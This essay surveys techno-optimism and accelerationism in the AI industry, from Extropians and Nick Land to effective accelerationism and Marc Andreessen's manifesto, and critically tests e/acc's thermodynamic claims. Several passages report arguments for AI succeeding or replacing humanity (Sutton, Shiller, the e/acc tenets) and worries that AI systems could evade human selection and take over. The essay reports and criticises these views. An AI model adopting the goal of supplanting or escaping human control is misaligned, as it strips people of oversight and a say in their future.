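# Techno-Optimism and Accelerationism in the AI Industry

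## What are techno-optimism and accelerationism, and where do they come from?

Techno-optimism is the belief that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and will solve most of humanity's major problems. Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological or capitalist change rather than restrain it. Both ideas are older than today's AI, and their histories are largely separate. Techno-optimism in its present form developed in American futurism and Californian business culture, while accelerationism developed in French and British philosophy. They came together in the AI industry in the early 2020s. Many people who build or fund AI expect it to cure diseases, end poverty and multiply wealth, and some conclude that companies should develop it as fast as they can.

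In September 2019 the journalist Brad Stone asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, what anyone could do about climate change. Bezos answered that with enough ingenuity and determination "you can invent your way out of any box". The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), calls this a classic example of the techno-optimist view.

### Three separate claims

Debates about AI often treat three claims as one: that technology has made human life better, that advanced AI will solve the problems that remain, and that companies should therefore build AI as fast as possible. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one or both of the first two and still reject the third.

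Danaher's model case for the claim about history is Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Pinker tracks life expectancy, child mortality, infectious disease, poverty, democratic government and many other measures over the past 250 to 300 years and finds large improvements on each. He credits much of this directly to inventions in farming and medicine, and credits those inventions to the spread of reason, science and humanism. Someone can accept all of this without being optimistic about the future. Danaher observes that many writers who celebrate the present regard its gains as fragile and worry about climate change and other threats, so they mainly want to protect what exists. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome humans' biological limits, by contrast often find the present grim because people age and die, and place their hopes in future technologies.

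Techno-optimists also differ in how much they claim. Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. In the strong version, good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for that. In the weak version, good may prevail by a small margin, and technology is important but not decisive. Defending any version requires the relevant facts, a set of values to measure them by, a judgement that the facts come out well on those values, and a reason to credit technology for the result. In a reply, the philosopher Peter Königs rejects this definition and contrasts it with a simpler one, on which techno-optimists believe that technology makes the world better. Someone who thinks the world is still bad, but less bad than it would be without vaccines, is a techno-optimist on the simpler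 definition but not on Danaher's.

The claim about history requires only the simpler definition. The forecast that AI will solve humanity's remaining problems is much closer to Danaher's strong version, which he considers indefensible because defending it would require knowledge that nobody has. He instead defends a modest optimism that depends on human effort and on institutions able to choose and test technologies well.

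The advice follows from the forecast only if delay does more harm than haste and going faster does not make the good outcome less likely. A doctor can believe that a new vaccine will save millions of lives and still want to finish the trials before anyone receives it. An optimist of Danaher's modest kind would have a reason to slow down whenever institutions lagged behind the technology.

### The AI terms in the dispute

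*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Some definitions are stricter. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in an interview with the American radio programme Science Friday, described AGI as the point where a computer can do anything a human can do. There is no agreed test for AGI, so people who agree on what current systems can do may still disagree about whether it has arrived. *Superintelligence* means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

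Many expectations of superintelligence rest on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. If each generation speeds up the work on the next, progress could accelerate without more human researchers. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow this loop, as could experiments that take a long time to run. Optimists think the loop might compress many decades of medical research into a few years. Others worry that the same speed would leave people less time to notice that something had gone wrong.

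Most of what might go wrong involves *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. A system can behave well throughout training for reasons that lead it to behave badly in new circumstances. Developers can repair this fault in a weak system, but some researchers fear that people might not be able to repair it in a superintelligence. They therefore count advanced AI as an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

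*Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. Some of its members work on existential risk from AI and urge AI companies to be careful. People who want those companies to move faster coined the name "effective accelerationism" as a play on "effective altruism."

### From utopian socialism to Silicon Valley

The hope that machines will bring about a good society had no fixed politics at first, and for a long time it was most common on the left. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), which imagined a technologically advanced socialist America, inspired hundreds of socialist clubs. The Bolsheviks planned a world of great factories and mechanised farms. In 1977, the philosopher Bernard Gendron reduced the modern form of the belief to four steps: a revolution in technology is under way, technological growth will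 continue, this growth will end economic scarcity, and the end of scarcity will remove every major social evil. Many promises about AI follow a similar argument. The last step is the most important and the least supported, because it assumes that people fight, oppress and exclude one another only because they lack goods.

In California in the late 1980s, the hope took a strongly free-market form. Max More, a philosopher, and T.O. Morrow published 50 copies of the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. *The Extropian Creed* traces the movement's growth through an e-mail list in 1991 and a first conference in 1994. The Extropians discussed life extension, machine intelligence, space settlement and "uploading", the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) described them as dismissive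 of limits to growth and eager to privatise the oceans and the air.

More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, set out the beliefs that Extropians shared. "Extropy" was his measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and opportunity, and Extropians sought to increase it without limit. They wanted faster progress and distrusted central control by experts, because they thought market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather. Most of this would be familiar to an accelerationist today. But More also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", provided that caution did not stifle advance. He warned against any faith that an outside force would deliver a better future, and urged people to build that future themselves, an attitude he called "dynamic optimism". Extropianism, the closest American ancestor of the present movement,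 therefore combined an extreme forecast with some reservations about speed.

Kurzweil supplied a timetable for these ideas. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that people wrongly expect the future to resemble the present, when technology advances exponentially because each advance helps produce the next. Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He has predicted since 1999 that AGI will arrive by 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a discussion of his ideas, he forecasts the "Singularity" for 2045, when people will merge with the intelligence they have created and multiply their own a billionfold. A better-known essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has the same title.

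The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value grows towards infinity. Kurzweil applies it to the rate of progress. But an ordinary exponential curve, however steep, has a finite value at every date, so the Singularity is best read as a metaphor for change too fast to follow, which is also how More used the word. The "law" is also an extrapolation. Decades of improvement in computer chips are a reason to expect better computers, but they are not evidence that the computers will serve people well, and the whole forecast of a solved world depends on that. If the Singularity is certain to come, as Kurzweil believes, the case for hurrying it has to rest on something other than making it happen, such as saving people who would die waiting.

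Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron gave this mixture of futurism and free markets its best-known name, the Californian Ideology. The London magazine *Mute* printed their essay in September 1995, and a revised version followed in 1996, according to the bibliography in Monoskop's *Richard Barbrook*. *The Californian Ideology* describes a fusion of San Francisco's bohemian culture with the high-tech industry, in which "everybody will be both hip and rich". Hippies had hoped that electronic media would create an open forum for direct democracy, while conservatives expected a perfect marketplace. Barbrook and Cameron argue that one ideology could hold both hopes because of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and takes society with it. If that is so, nobody has to choose between the two, and government can only get in the way. They cite Kevin Kelly, executive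 editor of *Wired*, for the idea that the market's "invisible hand" and Darwinian evolution are the same thing, which is close to what some accelerationists now argue about AI.

Their main factual objection was that the story contradicts the history of computing. The British government spent £17,470, a small fortune in 1834, on the Difference Engine, an early mechanical computer, and public money paid for much of what followed, including the internet. They also accused the ideology's followers of wilfully ignoring racism, poverty and environmental damage in California itself. The essay is a polemic with no survey behind it, so it is weak evidence of how many people in the industry thought this way. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) note in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* that the phrase has been a buzzword for criticising Silicon Valley for almost 30 years. But the combination of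 technological determinism and hostility to regulation is easy to recognise in the arguments over AI.

### Accelerationism as philosophy

The other tradition began with people who had no interest in defending business. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked what a revolutionary should do about capitalism, which constantly dissolves settled customs, places and loyalties, a process they called "deterritorialization". One option was to withdraw from the world market. Another was to go further in the market's direction and, in a phrase they took from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". Karl Marx had argued similarly in an 1848 speech, saying he favoured free trade because it would hasten the social revolution.

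Nick Land, a British philosopher, turned the suggestion into a doctrine. In the 1990s he was a leading figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective of staff and students at the University of Warwick who mixed French theory with science fiction and electronic dance music. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit. A negative feedback circuit, such as a thermostat, corrects any departure from a set point. Under capitalism, Land argues, commerce and industry stimulate each other, and nothing inside the loop slows it down. He writes that the process has no goal except its own growth and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master." As it speeds up, it becomes more automatic, and societies have less time to make decisions about it.

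Unlike Bezos, More and Kurzweil, who all say that technology will be good for people, Land separates acceleration from any promise of human benefit. He expects artificial intelligence to eventually leave humanity behind. He later moved to China and joined the "Dark Enlightenment", a current of thought that rejects democracy and equality.

The British critic Benjamin Noys gave "accelerationism" its present meaning in his book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), where, as *A Marxist heresy?* recounts, he used it critically. The word had appeared earlier in Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967). Others soon adopted Noys's term with pride. In May 2013 Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking, arguing that the left should stop retreating into local protest and take over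 modern technology for its own ends. They wrote that Nick Land "confuses speed with acceleration", because capitalism moves quickly but only in directions set by profit, and directs ingenuity into patent wars and slightly better gadgets. They wanted to use the existing infrastructure for common purposes, with economic planning and less work for everyone. They also rejected techno-utopianism, writing that technology was necessary "but never sufficient without socio-political action".

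Land replied that left-wing accelerationism was impossible, because anything able to keep social change accelerating would be capital. But he rules it out only by defining capital as whatever accelerates, which leaves open the practical question of whether a planned economy could innovate faster than a market one. Land's prediction about the movement held up better. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, finds that the left-wing version has faded while right-wing forms persist, including effective accelerationism, which he describes as borrowing from Land and from science fiction. Far-right extremists who commit violence to hasten social conflict also call themselves accelerationists, but they mean something different by the term.

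### The versions current in the AI industry

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared online in May 2022 in a newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. It combined Nick Land's picture of technology and markets as a self-propelling system with the older Californian belief that the result would be good.

*Doomers and boosters* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published by eNCA, says the dispute over AI had hardened into camps by September 2026. It places the investors Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Garry Tan among those who favor speed, along with Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the leading AI chips, and notes that accelerationists also make their fortunes from the technology's success. It puts Amodei among the "doomers", the accelerationists' hostile name for people who stress AI's dangers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI somewhere in between. These camps reflect what people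 say about danger and regulation, but they are a poor guide to what people expect AI to achieve. Amodei's predictions of cured diseases and rapid growth are among the boldest in the industry.

| Version | Who holds it | Position on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationism (e/acc) | Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Based Beff Jezos", and an online following | As fast as possible, with no restrictions on AI development |
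| Investors' techno-optimism | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Garry Tan | Fast, with markets in the lead; regulation is the main obstacle |
| The promises of company heads | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Divided: Huang wants to go faster, Altman warns of dangers while accelerating, and Amodei stresses the dangers most while also building leading models |
| Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain | Selective: speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of those that do the opposite |

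## What does effective accelerationism claim, and does its argument from physics work?

Economists and investors had argued for fast, unrestricted technological progress long before effective accelerationism (e/acc) appeared. Its founders added the argument that humanity should promote growth and intelligence because the laws of thermodynamics favour both. The physics results they cite are genuine but do not support their conclusions.

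### The movement from 2022 to 2026

Four people wrote the May 2022 newsletter under pseudonyms, including Bayeslord and Beff Jezos, a pun on the name of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Jezos announced the movement on Twitter the same month. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that Jezos admits the announcement was partly a joke. Many readers asked what it meant, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the movement's backers "absolutely bonkers".

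Jezos also had a serious purpose, which he explained in a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), by then using his real name, Guillaume Verdon. He had watched pessimism about technology spread online in late 2021 and early 2022. He thought this was dangerous because expecting decline makes it more likely, and he wanted to counter it with a movement of "viral optimism."

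The label caught on in 2023, when the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles. In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Xenogothic, a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, quotes Tan telling a critic that e/acc was nonpartisan and that he himself was "a moderate Democrat and centrist". In February 2024, Dodds reported in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that supporters wanted quite different things from the movement. The investor Nick Davidov had no interest in cosmic destiny and thought that progress generates the money to repair the harm it does. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer, believed that his work followed from the "thermodynamic will of the universe". Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and had hoped for an ally, looked for the movement's conferences and foundations and found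 none.

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Some board members had ties to effective altruism, so e/acc supporters saw the dismissal as an attempt to stop AGI. Verdon wrote that no one would ever trust "doomers" again. Altman soon got his job back, and his return became the movement's most celebrated victory. But a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in the decision, and that the directors had worried that Altman was gathering power and escaping their supervision.

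Two weeks later *Forbes* identified Verdon by matching recordings of his voice. He was a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had just founded Extropic to build chips that use the random electrical noise in circuits to run AI programs. Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors* reports an early funding round of $14.1 million. The company has since switched from superconducting circuits to ordinary transistors. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) presents a chip called Z1 with about 269,000 "pbits", tiny circuits that flip between 0 and 1 at random with adjustable odds. The company expects the chip to use less than one watt. It has finished the design and plans to give early users access in 2027.

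In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. Verdon had told Fridman in 2023 that he wanted "separation of AI and state", and had warned against governments and leading AI firms growing too close. He could fairly answer that Extropic is a small challenger to Nvidia, not one of those firms. Still, officials would be choosing which technology to back, and e/acc says markets do that better.

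By 2026 some commentators were calling e/acc dead. The name had almost vanished from X, formerly Twitter, and from popular technology podcasts. One explanation is that AI had become an everyday tool, so enthusiasm for it no longer set anyone apart. Another is that the movement got the deregulating government it wanted and no longer had opponents to fight. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues instead that accelerationists' support for Donald Trump backfired.

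Verdon is still active. He debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of defensive accelerationism, in March 2026, and his company is building hardware. But this doesn't show whether he still has followers, and it is hard to tell whether a movement with no members or foundations has ended. It seems that the label has faded but the policy positions remain common among investors, whom AFP was still sorting into rival camps in September 2026.

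### The argument, step by step

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a set of short points published in the Beff Jezos newsletter in July 2022, is the fullest statement of the founders' case.

1. Life arose because matter rearranges itself to capture energy from its surroundings, a process that the physicist Jeremy England calls "dissipative adaptation". The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to do any more work).
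2. Evolution continues this process, since more living things use up more free energy. Intelligence continues it further by helping organisms find resources, and consciousness appears once intelligence becomes large and complex enough.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people. Capitalism directs resources to the most useful of them, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. The founders credit this idea to Nick Land.
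4. Variety and competition beat central control. Regulators have poor information and crude models, and a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher links a population's variety to how fast it adapts.
5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by their energy use. In Carl Sagan's later version, a civilisation that uses P watts has the rating K = (log₁₀P − 6) / 10. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives a rating of roughly 0.73. A rating of 1 requires 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times as much, and a rating of 2 requires about the output of a star.

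Energy use is a poor measure of how well people live. If engineers halved the electricity a hospital needs, its patients would be no worse off, but the civilisation's rating would fall slightly. Extropic promotes its chips by saying they will do the same work with far less energy. Verdon could reply that cheaper computing leads people to use more of it, so total energy use still rises. That may well happen, but people would benefit from the extra computing, and they would benefit just as much if it used less energy.

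### What England's work shows

England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* in 2013. He started from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks had derived in the late 1990s. Take a small system in surroundings at temperature T, and follow one particular sequence of microscopic changes in which the system releases an amount of heat Q. The relation compares the chance of that sequence with the chance of the same sequence running in reverse:

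chance of running forwards / chance of running backwards = exp(Q / kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A process that releases heat equal to 10 kT is about 22,000 times more likely to run forwards than backwards. For everyday objects, the ratio is so large that nobody sees a process like an egg breaking run in reverse.

Verdon told Fridman that arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and releasing heat "are exponentially more likely". Crooks's relation does contain an exponential, but it compares the probability of a process only with that of its reversal, not with the probabilities of other things that might have happened instead. For example, knowing that a cracked egg will not uncrack doesn't tell us whether the cook will make an omelette or a cake.

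England used the relation to find the least heat that anything must release when it copies itself. Suppose that a replicator makes copies at rate g, and that a copy turns back into its raw materials, by the exact reverse of the copying process, at rate δ. Then

Q / kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g / δ)

where Q is the average heat released per copy and ΔS is the change in the system's internal entropy, in units of k. If a molecule makes one copy an hour and a copy reverts once in 10,000 hours on average, the right-hand side is ln(10,000), or about 9.2. With no change in internal entropy, each act of copying must release at least 9.2 kT of heat. England estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* releases less than six times its own minimum, which makes it a strikingly efficient replicator.

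The result gives the minimum heat that a replicator must release to grow. It does not show that releasing more heat produces more growth, since a replicator can release ten times the minimum and waste the difference. If anything, under the formula, a replicator that releases little heat has an advantage because it can make more copies from the same supply of energy.

England set out a bolder idea, dissipative adaptation, in 2015. It concerns systems driven from outside, such as molecules in flickering light. If two possible outcomes have similar energy and are equally easy to reach, the system is more likely to end up in the one whose formation absorbed and dissipated more work. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England simulated networks of chemical reactions and found that some settled into states unusually well matched to their energy source. This suggests that lifelike behaviour can begin without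 natural selection.

However, outcomes usually differ in how easy they are to reach, and that difference can outweigh the effect of dissipation. The idea also concerns how much energy a system absorbed on the way to a state, not how much it continues to absorb there. A wine glass that shatters at a singer's note absorbed energy before it broke, but the pieces no longer resonate. *Low rattling* (2021), a later paper by Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues, even found a tendency towards calm. Swarms of simple robots settled into the patterns of movement in which their own motors jostled them least.

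Dodds calls England's theory "novel but contested". Even if it is right, it explains only how some matter might become lifelike under some conditions. England has not derived from it that the universe generally favours civilisations that use more energy. The founders also attribute this preference to a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that conflates three separate results.

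### Diamonds, fires and brains

Even if thermodynamics did favour growth, it would not follow that growth should be fast, because thermodynamics gives the direction of a change and not its speed. At room temperature and pressure, thermodynamics favours diamond turning into graphite, yet some natural diamonds are more than a billion years old. To change form, their atoms would have to pass through arrangements of much higher energy, and at ordinary temperatures they almost never do. Chemists study the speed of reactions separately, in kinetics, and they often take great care to keep energy-releasing reactions slow because fast ones can explode.

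The link between dissipation and intelligence is no stronger, because a fire can give off heat much faster than a person. Verdon correctly told Fridman that a person produces far more heat than a rock of the same mass. But seventy kilograms of dry wood hold roughly a billion joules, and a fire that burns them in three hours gives off about 100 kilowatts, a thousand times the output of a person at rest. If success meant producing entropy as fast as possible, a forest fire would be more successful than the forest or any animal living in it.

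A defender can reply that a fire soon runs out of fuel, while an intelligent species finds new fuel and might one day use the output of whole stars. Over billions of years, intelligence might dissipate the most energy. That is possible, but it is a forecast about what intelligent beings will do, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about heat. Evolution produces intelligence where it helps an organism to reproduce, and most organisms reproduce well without much of it. Bacteria have thrived for more than three billion years without brains. Brains also need a lot of energy, with the human one using about a fifth of the body's energy at rest.

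### Markets and Fisher's theorem

The step from organisms to economies relies on an analogy. Markets resemble a thinking system in one respect, which is that prices gather scattered information that no single person has. Free-market economists made this point long before e/acc, and the Extropians repeated it. But e/acc's founders go further and treat a firm's success as a sign that it is useful to civilisation. Verdon also applies this to people. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, reported his view that the two billionaires had earned the right to shape that future. Yet a firm can also grow by polluting a river that others must clean up, or by buying out its competitors.

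The founders cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, to show that variety makes a system adapt faster. They state it as a law that average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Fisher proved a narrower result, which covers only the part of the change that comes from natural selection acting on inherited differences. It leaves out all other causes, such as a worsening climate or a new disease.

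In the simplest case, where each type of organism produces exact copies of itself in an unchanging environment, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If two equally common types leave an average of 1.0 and 1.2 offspring respectively, mean fitness is 1.1. Each type lies 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01, and mean fitness should rise by 0.01 / 1.1, or about 0.009. Counting the offspring directly gives the same result, because the fitter type makes up 0.6 / 1.1 of the next generation, about 54.5 per cent, which raises the mean to about 1.109.

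This example doesn't show whether anyone is better off. "Fitness" in the theorem means the number of offspring, so a strain of influenza that spreads faster is fitter in this sense. Applied to companies, the theorem would imply that the kinds that multiply fastest become more common, which is nearly true by definition. Even then, it would apply only if new companies copied old ones as faithfully as bacteria copy their genes.

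The theorem also fits badly with the advice to leave markets alone, because selection uses up the variety it depends on. In the example, the fitter type spreads until it is the only one left, at which point variance is zero and adaptation stops. The equivalent in an economy is monopoly. Verdon sees this danger. He told Fridman that AI depends too heavily on Nvidia for chips, on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them and on the Dutch firm ASML for the machines that print them. A person who valued variety above all might well want government interventions such as strict competition law and public research funding.

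The founders' criticism of central control is stronger, and it does not depend on thermodynamics. They argue that an economy is too complex and changeable for officials to model, that information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy, and that a few corrupt or mistaken people at the top can damage everything below them. The failures of Soviet planning support this criticism, but it is a much stronger argument against running an economy in detail than against setting limits. Governments did not need a model of the whole economy to ban lead in petrol. Verdon himself relies on one such limit when he says that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, since courts have to enforce liability.

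Verdon also treats forecasts of disaster and forecasts of success differently. When Fridman asked him how likely AI is to kill everyone, he answered that society is a chaotic system in which small uncertainties grow exponentially, so nobody can calculate such odds. Yet in the same interview he said that physics shows the future will be "better and grander statistically", although "better" is not a quantity that physicists measure. If chaos rules out a forecast of disaster, it should make people equally cautious about a forecast of success.

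### From what happens to what people should do

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. A description of the world implies a duty only when combined with a premise about what is valuable. Even if every physical claim in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* were true, a reader could still ask why anyone should help the universe produce entropy, since it will do so anyway.

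A reader's comment below the text illustrates the objection with a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should decay and feed other living things. Even if the doctor is right about the biology, that is no reason to let her die. Thomas Henry Huxley, Charles Darwin's most famous defender, made the same argument in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, which held that moral progress depends on combating the cosmic process rather than imitating it.

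Defenders reply that e/acc does not require people to accept whatever happens. They value life that preserves and spreads itself, so they would count a plague that wiped out humanity as a setback and a cure for cancer as progress. This position is coherent, but its value judgement comes from the defenders, not from thermodynamics. Verdon sometimes argues this way himself. He told Fridman that consciousness is precious and that people have a responsibility to spread it to preserve it. He also spoke of a responsibility to the many humans a larger civilisation could support.

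Those are ordinary moral arguments, and some effective altruists make nearly the same ones. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of both movements, told Dodds that the quarrel between them is "a family dispute". But the effective altruists give the opposite advice about speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the value of speed and safety if the goal is to have as many good lives as possible across the whole future of the universe. Delay reduces the number of possible lives, because stars burn unused in the meantime. But the universe will last so long that cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. To reject this conclusion, an accelerationist has to show that going slowly makes disaster more likely or give up the cosmic goal, and the laws of thermodynamics do not help with either.

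The founders' second answer is that resistance is futile. Verdon told Fridman that the world will converge on whatever arrangement of matter grows the most, "just from like physical principles". On this view, people can either join the acceleration or "get left behind" and return to a primitive life in the forest. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) objects that the movement presents a choice as an inevitability and puts human dignity second to it.

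People who care about their own survival have good reason to take the founders' warning seriously, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival, and a country that does so may lose power. But this is advice about competition, and competitors can sometimes agree on limits, as governments did when they banned biological weapons. Although the Soviet Union secretly broke that agreement, no law of physics prevented states from making it or most of them from keeping it.

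Verdon's own examples suggest that societies can choose to do without some energy. He complained to Fridman that green movements had led Germany to shut down nuclear power stations, which left it dependent on Russia. Germany may have been foolish, and it suffered for it, but it did not collapse or return to pre-industrial life. Verdon also believes that optimism and pessimism help to bring about the futures they predict, which is why he founded a movement. If belief can change the future, the future is not already fixed, and people still have to decide which future would be good.

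### Would machine successors be acceptable?

The most controversial tenet is that the future need not belong to biological life. The founders write in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and ...". They argue that consciousness will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and add that humans would never have existed if earlier species had been able to prevent new branches of evolution.

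Informal surveys in 2023 suggested that perhaps only 15 per cent of people who used the e/acc label would be content for AI to replace humanity. Verdon sounded milder speaking to Fridman than he had in writing. He thought that in the most likely future, people would augment themselves with AI and live alongside machines with no biological parts.

Fridman asked Verdon about an argument by Dan Hendrycks, who directs a research organisation called the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks agrees with Verdon that AI development is an evolutionary process, but he expects natural selection to favour AI systems over people and thinks this could end in human extinction. Verdon replied that the market does the selecting, because companies run the AI systems that customers find useful, and that AI will therefore become friendly to people, as wolves did when they became dogs.

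The comparison explains why today's systems are mostly helpful, but it holds only while humans choose which systems spread. Dog breeders were cleverer than their dogs and controlled which ones had puppies. If AI systems come to run companies, design their successors and buy from one another, usefulness to humans may no longer determine which systems spread. Verdon answered that it wasn't clear that AI alone would beat humans and AI working together. He may be right, but he gave no reason to expect the partnership to last once humans contribute little to it.

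Some respected AI researchers hold similar views without any reference to e/acc or thermodynamics. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for succession by AI and not to resist it. In a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no single government or agreed plan, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said people can then choose whether to regard these beings as their offspring and take pride in them or to be horrified.

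Sutton's argument is better than the one from physics because each step is a claim about people and machines that others can dispute. The last step is the weakest. Intelligence helps people gain power, but the most intelligent people in a country rarely govern it, and laws, property and force all affect who does. The argument is also mainly about what will happen, so someone who accepted every step might still want to delay succession for as long as possible, or make sure humans keep a secure place afterwards.

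The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues directly for the value judgement. He concludes that if people could create artificial beings whose lives would go much better than human lives, and there were not enough resources for both, it would be better for the artificial beings to replace humanity. On this view, preferring humans regardless of whose lives would go better is a prejudice in favour of one's own species. Elon Musk has said that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for much the same reason.

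One can reject that prejudice and still object to replacement. A person can give a conscious machine's interests the same weight as her own without agreeing that it may take her house or her life. Children succeed their parents without needing to remove them first, and parents usually choose to have them, whereas nobody has asked most of humanity whether it wants successors of this kind. Shiller's defenders can answer that replacement might be gradual and peaceful, with people having fewer children over several generations. That would remove the objection about killing, but many people would still want a say in whether their societies end.

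Replacement would also be worth nothing if the successors had no experiences, because no one would benefit even if the machines filled a galaxy and reached the top of the Kardashev scale. The founders see no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, meaning capable machines with no inner life, because they expect such machines to lose out to conscious ones. They give no evidence for this, and no accepted test can show whether a machine is conscious. Competition would instead eliminate consciousness if it used energy without improving performance.

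## Why do Marc Andreessen and other investors see technology and markets as humanity's best hope?

Marc Andreessen believes that technology and markets together produce nearly everything good in human life, and that AI will make both far more productive. He helped write Mosaic, an early web browser, in 1993 and then co-founded the browser company Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies and depends on a few of them growing very large. He reaches conclusions similar to those of effective accelerationism, but he argues from economics and relies little on the movement's arguments from physics.

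Marc Andreessen made his case in two essays in 2023. Andreessen Horowitz published the first, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in June. Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023). In October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) extended the case to technology in general, in about 5,000 words of short statements that mostly begin "We believe".

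### The argument

Together, the two essays contain an argument with six premises and a conclusion.

1. Growth is the source of human welfare. Societies "grow or die", and people in a stagnant society end up fighting over what exists.
2. Growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are falling and resources have limits, so only technology can sustain growth for ever.
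3. Markets find the best uses for technology, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers and no planner can collect it.
4. Technology and markets feed each other. New technology lowers prices, people spend what they save on other things, and entrepreneurs invent more things to sell them.
5. Intelligence is the strongest lever of all because it improves everything else people do, and AI expands it.
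6. AI will not turn on people, because it is a tool that people own and control.
7. Slowing AI therefore costs lives. Andreessen calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

Andreessen calls the loop between technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from Nick Land. Unlike Land, who saw humans as serving the machine, Andreessen writes that it "works for us".

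Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology under names such as sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, risk management and existential risk. His other enemies include central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies and the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. These ideas have little in common. They range from central planning, which caused famines in the Soviet Union, to risk management, which is a routine part of running an airline.

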